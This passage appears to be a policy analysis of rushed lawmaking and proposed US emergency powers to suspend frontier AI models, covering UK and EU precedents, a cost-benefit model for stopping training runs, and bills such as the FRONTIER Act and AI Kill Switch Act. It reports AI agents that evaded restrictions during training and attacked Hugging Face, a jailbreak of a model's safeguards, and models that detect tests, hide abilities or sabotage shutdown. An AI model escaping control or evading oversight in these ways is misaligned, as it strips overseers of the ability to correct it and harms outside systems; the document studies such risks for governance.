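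The inquiry's best evidence of damage comes from a late amendment to a bill otherwise moving at normal speed. In 2002 ministers added a clause to an immigration bill to withhold support from destitute asylum seekers who had not claimed asylum promptly. A joint committee on human rights reported that it could hardly imagine a case in which ministers could do this without violating someone's rights. The House of Commons had less than 15 minutes to debate the clause. After many court cases, the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the clause unworkable for essentially the reason the committee had given.

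In this case, someone had found the fault before the vote, but MPs had almost no time to discuss it. The government had a majority and might have won anyway. Still, the case is a warning for Congress, where members have tried to attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill. An AI clause added to a large bill in its final days may get less scrutiny than a separate bill that Congress passes in a week.

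The committee recommended that ministers explain publicly why each part of a fast-tracked bill was urgent, whether existing law was sufficient, who outside government had influenced the proposal, and how Parliament would review the law later. The government accepted that it should explain and justify fast-tracking, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). Ministers do not always explain fully. Baroness Laing of Elderslie, a member of the committee, later complained in the Lords that the notes to another bill had left some of the committee's questions unanswered, according to Hansard.

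### The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014

Four years after that promise, ministers asked Parliament to pass a surveillance law in less than a week. On 8 April 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union had declared invalid an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications. British regulations depended on the directive. The government published a replacement bill on 10 July and introduced it on 14 July, and it was law by 17 July. Ministers worried that companies would start deleting records the police might need, according to the law firm Penningtons (2014).

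The House of Commons completed all its stages of the UK's emergency data retention bill on 15 July 2014. Hansard's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill (Business of the House)* (2014) shows that a minister proposed the timetable at 12.45 p.m. and that debate on the bill's principle had to end by 5 p.m. The party leaderships had already agreed to support the bill, and few MPs resisted. ITPro's *Emergency Data Retention Bill passed through parliament* reported a vote of 436 to 49.

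The government created much of the urgency itself. Just Security (2014), an online law journal, asked why ministers had taken three months to respond to the ruling if the problem was so urgent. If they had published a draft in May, MPs would have had several weeks to study it, and the police would have gone no longer without records.

Two MPs, Labour's Tom Watson and the Conservative David Davis, challenged the Act in court with help from the campaign group Liberty. On 17 July 2015, exactly a year after the bill became law, the High Court found sections 1 and 2 incompatible with fundamental rights, according to Open Rights Group's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*. Those rights were privacy and data protection under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges objected that the Act did not limit the use of the records to serious crime or require a court or other independent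 body to approve access. The Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in January 2018, more than a year after the Act had expired.

These defects recurred when Parliament took more time. It debated the replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for most of a year after committees had studied a draft, but in April 2018 the High Court found that the new law's rules on stored records had the same two faults. The government and the courts disagreed about how much protection people's records needed, and more time in Parliament had not settled the matter. The main effect of the four-day timetable was that MPs voted before they could hear the objections.

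Speed also gave the opposition some bargaining power. In return for cross-party support, the Act required the home secretary to appoint the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to examine the whole law on investigatory powers. Members of Congress asked to vote quickly on an AI bill could demand a similar review, which would be more useful if the reviewer had a right to see developers' records.

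The 2014 case resembles AI regulation in that private companies held the relevant information and the subject was technical. But ministers knew about the court ruling for three months, whereas a legislature could have no warning of an AI accident. The case supports publishing drafts early, and is much less useful for judging how fast to move once an emergency has begun.

### How the European Commission used urgency

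A government can also cut scrutiny short before a proposal reaches parliament. The European Commission has an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws. Under its own rules, it normally compares the likely effects of several options in an impact assessment and consults the public for at least 12 weeks. It can skip both steps in cases of "political urgency", a term the rules do not define.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates maladministration by EU institutions. After complaints from civil society groups, she examined three cases in which the Commission had skipped an impact assessment because of urgency. Her staff inspected the Commission's files, and the Commission answered questions in writing. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) sets out the findings.

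| Subject of the proposals | Commission's reason for urgency | What the Ombudsman found |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains (February 2025) | The EU economy was losing competitiveness | An email ordered a shorter evidence document but gave no reason. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, from Friday evening to Saturday evening, to comment. |
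| Migrant smuggling (November 2023) | Police needed more support, and migration was rising | The Commission produced no written record of the decision to skip the assessment. The evidence appeared four and a half to five and a half months later. |
| Environmental conditions on farm subsidies (March 2024) | Farmers were protesting, in some places violently | The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations. It published its evidence seven months after the law had passed. |

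Commission departments normally have ten working days to comment on a proposal, but only 48 hours in urgent cases. The evidence document that replaces an impact assessment is due within three months. In November 2025, Anjinho concluded that the failings together amounted to maladministration.

The Commission replied that its rules were not legally binding and that all three situations had been urgent. It pointed out that the European Parliament and the Council had adopted the farm proposal within two months, almost unchanged. This shows how much they wanted to end the protests, but it is little indication of whether the evidence was sound, because the Commission had not yet published that evidence.

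In April 2026 the European Commission listed the factors it would consider in deciding whether a proposal was urgent, including the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her cases in June but found the last factor too vague. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) warned that urgent lawmaking could become the EU's usual method. She also noted that the Commission had promised to record requests from its departments for exemptions, but in the cases she examined its leadership had ordered the exemptions.

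Anjinho's inquiry is stronger evidence than the Lords testimony about what officials skip when they are in a hurry, because her staff saw the files. But it covers only three cases, all of which had drawn complaints, so it does not show how often the Commission acts this way. It also does not show whether the laws were bad, because Anjinho left it to legislators to judge the evidence behind them. The inquiry matters for AI because the Commission also proposes changes to the AI Act. A definition of urgency that includes political context could apply almost whenever AI is in the news.

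### Parliaments during the pandemic

Covid-19 put many legislatures under pressure at the same time, which allows a broader comparison than studying single laws does. In *COVID-19 and Legislative Activity* (2020), Waismel-Manor, Bar-Siman-Tov and colleagues recorded whether legislatures in 159 countries had limited their work early in the pandemic. They found no relationship between the severity of a country's outbreak and the limits on its legislature. Legislatures in weaker democracies were at greater risk of such limits, and remote-work technology helped others continue.

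The worst-hit countries did not restrict their parliaments the most, which suggests that political choices mattered more than the virus itself. However, early case counts were unreliable, and a comparison like this cannot prove why any one parliament stopped. The study also measured whether legislatures kept working, not how well they examined government proposals. The British Parliament, for example, was sitting in March 2020 when it passed the Coronavirus Act within days.

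An AI emergency would be less likely than an infectious disease to stop members from meeting, unless it disabled communications or power. A government that wanted to suspend normal scrutiny after an AI incident would therefore need a better reason than the incident alone.

### Reasons to act quickly

If a legislature waits for proof that frontier AI is harmful, that proof may be a disaster. California's governor commissioned an expert report on frontier AI in 2024, after vetoing a safety bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, but that experts disagree on how likely this is. They advised policymakers to use predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as evidence of past harms. On that view, a legislator who requires proof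 of past harm before acting is ignoring much of the available evidence.

AI systems have also improved faster than forecasters expected. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected it to solve about 13 per cent, and it solved 50 per cent. If a legislature plans a two-year review, the models it set out to study may be replaced several times before the review ends.

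Rules are often easier to impose before people depend on a technology. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the resulting dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time it knows, change has become slow and expensive. If hospitals and banks rely on a model, an order to suspend it hurts their patients and customers as well as the developer. Bommasani and colleagues likewise argue that early choices can shape a technology for a long time, citing the design of the internet as an example.

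A poor definition in the first federal AI law could be copied into later laws, contracts and company procedures, which would make it hard to remove. The case for early action is therefore stronger for powers that a legislature can easily change than for a permanent framework.

### Reasons to wait

Some alarms turn out to be false. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but a legislature that halted an industry over a similar fear would have done real damage and might struggle to win support for the next warning.

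Politicians also gain from being seen to act. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary behind the 1974 terrorism law, later said his best headline ever was "Jenkins acts", according to Chilcot. The headline did not mention what he had done. A bill can show that politicians are acting without dealing with the cause of an incident. Lieu, for instance, described the Kill Switch Act as a way to shut down a model that turned out to be dangerous after its developer had completed it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had begun evading their restrictions during training.

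Haste also gives more power to whoever drafted the bill. Eric Metcalfe of the human rights group JUSTICE told the Lords inquiry that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years in which Parliament had refused a government's request to fast-track a bill. In the United States, AI developers might be the ones who have a draft ready. After a law takes effect, an official has to interpret it. According to WLRN, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Members of Congress would want time to discuss how much evidence that phrase required and whether an administration could use it against a company it disliked.

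*Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), the Lords committee's guide for ministers and officials, says that Parliament should not fast-track changes that are meant to be permanent, and that bills should avoid broad or vague powers. A legislature could follow this advice by passing a narrow, temporary power to halt a dangerous training run within days, and leaving licensing and liability to the normal timetable.

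Preparation eases the trade-off between speed and care. In 1969, as the crisis in Northern Ireland grew, the British government commissioned draft legislation and a handbook on how to pass bills quickly. Chilcot said both proved very important four years later. But secret preparation avoids scrutiny altogether. Clive Walker, a professor of criminal justice, criticised the Home Office for preparing its terrorism measures privately in 1973 and producing them only after an atrocity, when MPs were least vigilant. Congress is better placed because the main AI bills are already public. Committees could hold hearings on the bills' emergency clauses now, without the pressure of an imminent vote.

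### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help a legislature or an official decide whether to halt a training run before a full review. Let *C* be the cost of the stop, *H* the harm from an accident, and *p* the chance that the accident happens before the review ends. If the stop would prevent the accident, it is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *H*.

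Suppose, using invented figures, that a 30-day stop costs $2 billion in lost work and delayed products, and that an accident would cost $200 billion. The stop breaks even if *p*, the chance that it prevents an accident, is 1 per cent. It prevents an expected $1 billion of harm if *p* is 0.5 per cent, which is too little to justify it, and $3 billion if *p* is 1.5 per cent, which is enough. Nobody can currently estimate the danger of a particular training run to within a percentage point, so two careful officials could read the same warning and reach opposite decisions.

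The length of the review matters as much as the danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 0.08 per cent a month, far below the break-even point in the example. But losing everyone would be far worse than losing $200 billion. At 0.08 per cent, a 30-day stop that removed the month's risk entirely would pay for itself if *H* were more than about $2.4 trillion.

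That last condition is easy to overlook. When *H* is enormous, almost any stop seems worthwhile unless someone asks how much danger it removes. If half the risk would remain because a rival is training a similar model, the break-even chance in the first example doubles to 2 per cent. A pause may only postpone the accident if the developer doesn't use it to find and fix the fault.

Suppose the 1.5 per cent estimate rests on one unconfirmed warning, which officials think has a 5 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of an accident is 30 per cent within 30 days and 60 per cent within a year. An inspection takes 30 days and shows for certain whether the warning was right. Repairing the fault would take the rest of the year, and every month of stoppage costs $2 billion.

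| Decision | Expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run for a year | $24 billion | $6 billion | −$18 billion |
| Inspect while the run continues, and stop it if the warning is right | $1.1 billion | $3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Stop for 30 days to inspect, and extend the stop if the warning is right | $3.1 billion | $6 billion | $2.9 billion |

The short stop comes out best because officials pay for the other 11 months only if the inspection confirms the danger. Under a fixed one-year stop, they would have to pay for all 12 even though the warning is probably wrong. The two approaches differ by $20.9 billion in the example, but would differ by only $2.2 billion if the warning had a 90 per cent chance of being right. A short, reversible measure is therefore much more attractive than a long one when the evidence is weak.

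Very weak evidence may not justify even a short stop. If the chance that the warning was right fell from 5 to 2 per cent, the losses from the stop would slightly exceed the harm it prevented, and officials would do better to inspect while the run continued.

The example assumes that an inspection will give a clear answer in a month, which may be optimistic for a system that can behave differently when it detects a test. If the inspection were inconclusive, officials would face the original choice again and might keep extending the stop to protect themselves from blame. A legislature can reduce that danger by stating in advance what evidence would end a stop. It also has to make the stop reversible in practice by letting developers keep their weights and data so that they can resume training later. Cities have used short stops before, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with some genetic research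 in 1976.

The calculation doesn't account for who bears the losses. Much of the loss from a stop falls on the developer and its investors, though patients waiting for new treatments may lose out too, while an accident could hurt people who never used the product. The calculation also treats one decision in isolation, but a government that stops runs in response to flimsy warnings may drive developers to other countries. It is mainly useful for helping people who disagree about a stop identify whether they disagree about the chance of harm, its size, or what the stop would achieve.

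### How a deadline loosened the AI Act

Time pressure can weaken existing rules as well as produce new ones. The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess loan applications. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them (Euronews, 2025). It did so partly because companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

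The deadline then put pressure on the legislators, because if they had not finished by 2 August, companies would have come under the duties without the standards. The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June (Secure Privacy, 2026). The package entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

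Besides changing dates, the package banned further uses of AI, gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some of these changes made the law stricter. But legislators had to settle them as the August deadline approached, and those who wanted the delay had a strong reason not to hold up the rest of the package.

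This process was much slower than the British one in 2014. The EU institutions had about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act, and both Parliament and Council voted. The Ombudsman's inquiry did not cover it. The process changed little for frontier training. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), the deal negotiators reached in May kept August 2026 as the date when the AI Office starts enforcing the duties on general-purpose models.

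The delay may still have been sensible, since a company can hardly follow a standard that does not exist. But the harm it causes is easier to ignore than the harm from a stop. For another 16 months, faulty systems may turn down job applicants and borrowers who would have had more protection under the original timetable, and many of them will never learn why. A frontier law could be delayed in the same way if its duties depend on standards that an agency has yet to write. Congress could require developers to follow their own published safety plans until the agency finishes, so that they would still have some duty if the standards were late.

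## Emergency orders to stop a model

An emergency order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict a model at short notice because of imminent danger. Congress has not passed a law creating such a power over AI models. When the Trump administration wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export rules instead. The next month, two of the House members who questioned that decision introduced bills that would create a power specifically for such orders.

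### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group without some of those safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported.

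Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and concluded that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the letter contained no evidence against its account.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as the first known use of American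 export controls on a particular frontier model.

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence activity by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

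Both provisions apply only if something is exported. A foreigner who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best counter-argument is that a rival could ask the model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the same rules let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

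The restriction lasted 18 days. In late June Commerce let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks" in his announcement, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

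### What Commerce told Congress

On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain his legal authority, the technical evaluations, the review process and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin.

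Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, took questions at a House budget hearing in July, about two weeks after the restriction ended. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House beforehand. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to another part of Commerce.

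Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. On 31 July the Congressional Research Service listed options for Congress, including closer oversight, new legislation and waiting for the courts, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*.

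### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte responded with section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's rewrite may still change. As introduced, the section would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but would not have to follow the advice.

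The U.S. House bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than $1 billion in property damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

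The secretary could issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination that such a risk exists. Normally the company would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger were too imminent for that, the secretary could issue the order at once, explain in writing why there was no time for notice, and promptly afterwards give the company its chance to fix the problem.

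Every order would have to identify the model, describe the dangerous conduct, list the restrictions and state what would end them. An order could be narrow, for example barring one group of users or allowing training to continue only with a specified safeguard. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the restrictions by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

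A final order would also require a written finding from the secretary that set out the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would also need a technical assessment that applied them. Section 8 does not oblige the secretary to publish any methods, so the secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring an assessment in every case.

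At the company's request, the secretary would hold a hearing before issuing the final order. The company could see all the information behind the provisional order, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the secretary, who issued the provisional order, could also choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision.

The section also has a gap for models still in training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through a run of that size could argue that no frontier model exists yet, so the secretary has nothing to suspend. The definition of a developer avoids this problem by including anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, and Congress could extend the definition of a frontier model in the same way.

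### From day 0 to day 135

The table shows the longest timeline the bill allows for an order, assuming the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing and the secretary's decision |
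| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A company could shorten the provisional order by applying early. The order lapses seven days after the secretary decides on the company's application or on day 45, whichever comes first. If the company applied on day 1, the decision would be due by day 31 and the order would lapse by day 38. The secretary would gain nothing by delaying the hearing, because a final order has to wait for the decision and the provisional order would still lapse on day 45.

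The secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal would need a new written finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to rescind an order early if the company met the stated conditions or the risk had passed, and would have 14 days to respond to a company's application for rescission.

After an order lapsed, the secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts were materially different. Without that rule, a secretary could keep a model offline indefinitely, without proving anything, by issuing consecutive 45-day orders.

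### Congress would be told, and courts would have to wait

The Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber would receive the order within three days. If the order ended, they would learn within seven days. They would also get a report twice a year on the use of the power. If a similar rule had applied in June, Congress would have had Lutnick's reasons by 15 June, before any member had written to ask for them.

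Members would not vote on the order at any stage. They could hold a hearing or criticise the secretary, but under the *Chadha* ruling they could end an order only by passing a law. The secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, so for up to 45 days the committees might be its only readers outside Commerce and the company.

No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

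If the secretary never issued a final order, the company would never get that review. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so under section 8 it could have begun and ended without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Delaying review protects an urgent order from a hasty injunction, but it also allows a secretary with a weak case to impose a 45-day stop and let it lapse. Congress could fix this by letting a company challenge a provisional order after it ends, which would not interfere with the response to an emergency.

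The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That exception might not cover a company that accepted the law but believed the secretary had used it to punish the company's political speech.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not enforce an order that bypassed it. This rule might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce described its concern as national security and exports. A future secretary could avoid section 8 by doing the same.

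### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
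| What triggers it | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| When it expires | After 45 days, or 90 days for a final order | No stated expiry |
| What Congress receives | The order within three days | A report with no deadline |
| How the company appeals to the secretary | A hearing, if it applies within 10 days | A petition within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days |
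| When a court can review the order | After a final order | At once, if the company files within 60 days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day |

Lieu and Moran's bill would give companies faster access to a court, but an order would stay in force until the secretary or a court ended it. If the secretary did not answer a company's petition within five days, the petition would count as denied. The bill does not require the secretary to state what the company must do to get the order lifted, and it sets no deadline for the report to Congress.

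An incident would be covered if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut it down; did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage; hid an ability, intention or action from monitoring; or pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Only the second requires harm. The last is very broad, since a model that ignores part of an instruction could be said to pursue an unintended goal. However, any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

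The listed measures are stopping a model from answering, cutting off users and shutting the model down. The list is illustrative, so the secretary might also be able to halt training. A company could fairly object, however, that the bill mentions development only in passing.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify

The sponsors said the bill dealt with two recent incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic models whose hacking abilities had led Commerce to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Neither incident would probably have triggered an order.

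The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI had said publicly that the Hugging Face attack took place during an internal evaluation, so its lawyers could claim the exclusion. The government could reply that the attack was no longer part of a test once it reached Hugging Face's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would have a strong reason to rely on that phrase.

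The agents' earlier conduct is a stronger basis for an order, because they first got online during training, which is not obviously a test. But the bill may not cover that conduct. It applies to a company that offers a system to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and OpenAI did not plan to release these research models. The cybersecurity agency could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but it could not change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the testing exclusion.

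The Anthropic case fits even less well. A user who gets past a model's safeguards has misused it, but the model has not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. The bill would not have authorised the June order, but Commerce could still have used export law because the bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no clause making it the only route.

The dates help explain the mismatch. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters could not have had that case in mind. They had a sensible reason for the exclusion, because testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving people and resisting shutdown, and would do less of this if each success could lead to a federal order. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would protect that work and still allow an order when a model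 escapes.

### Anthropic's draft and the case for asking a judge first

In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No agency or official could halt a model on its own authority.

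Critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", and the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft made it much harder to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agreed that it was weaker but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*).

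The two proposals use the same thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people, but Anthropic's lists fewer kinds of danger, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. The main difference is that section 8 stops the model while the company argues its case, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running while the government argues for stopping it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reproduces the statement and disputes it. Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and said such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use it. He also pointed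 out that a judge could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

The blogger replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The government, on this view, should take the model down first and argue afterwards. But under the workplace law Cimino had in mind, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. If Anthropic's bill allowed the same, a stop might take hours. The delay would be much more serious if Commerce had to prove its full case first, especially since its evidence might come mainly from an evaluator the company had chosen.

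The blogger also complained that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the thresholds. That is less clear, because both texts concern the damage a model could do. An official who learned that hundreds of agents were breaking into outside systems might reasonably have feared a billion dollars in losses, even though the actual damage was far smaller.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's pre-emption wording but did not commit to changing the court procedure. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft. Cimino also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the administration could still send another letter like the one in June, and the company would have a judge's protection only when Commerce chose to use the new law.

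### China's four phases

The American proposals deal mostly with issuing the order, while Chinese emergency law also covers what happens before and after. It divides every emergency into four phases. Officials first try to prevent the emergency and prepare for it, then watch for early signs, respond when it happens, and finally repair the damage. A national emergency plan published in February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

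Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest what each phase could require of frontier developers.

| Phase | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards that tighten as a model's dangerous abilities grow, and direct channels for reporting incidents to officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities, and checks by computing providers for models copying themselves |
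| Response and rescue | Suspending public and internal access to a critically dangerous model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and exercises that simulate past incidents |

These are recommendations, and existing Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. Regulators have, however, acted quickly against software already in use. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. Limiting the state's own use of a product is much easier than ordering a developer to stop training a model.

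Congress could copy the exercises without adopting the rest of the system. Lieu and Moran's bill would make companies maintain a shutdown capability, but neither the bill nor section 8 provides for a rehearsal in which officials serve a practice order and the company carries it out. A rehearsal would reveal problems such as the one in June, when Anthropic cut off all users in response to an order aimed at foreigners because it could not tell which users were foreign.

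### Orders against companies the government dislikes

An administration could use an emergency power to punish a critic or help a competitor. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation, and two courts issued conflicting early rulings. When the export letter arrived four months later, some observers suspected the government was singling the company out again.

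Nobody has shown that it was. Kessler maintained that the order followed from a risk assessment, and Commerce lifted it in under three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to ruin the company. But officials could not dispel the suspicion while they kept their evidence private. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* argued that closed-door decisions based on unpublished reports fall far short of the standard AI governance needs.

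Each text protects against abuse differently. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress, and it limits repeated orders. Lieu and Moran would require the secretary to consult two other officials and would let the company go to court immediately. Anthropic would have a judge decide from the start, which is the strongest protection against abuse but the slowest in a real emergency. A combination might work better than any one of them. The order would take effect at once but lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it.

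The threat of an order may be harder to control than the order itself. A company that expects to lose weeks of sales may agree to demands that have no legal basis. At the $2 billion a month assumed in the earlier cost example, a 45-day stop would cost $3 billion. Section 8 would help a little by requiring the secretary to put the conditions for lifting an order in writing, so that others could not easily be added later. It would not cover a demand made by telephone before any order existed.

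### Orders that arrive too late

An order is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so even a secretary who could issue an order within minutes would have been too late to prevent it.

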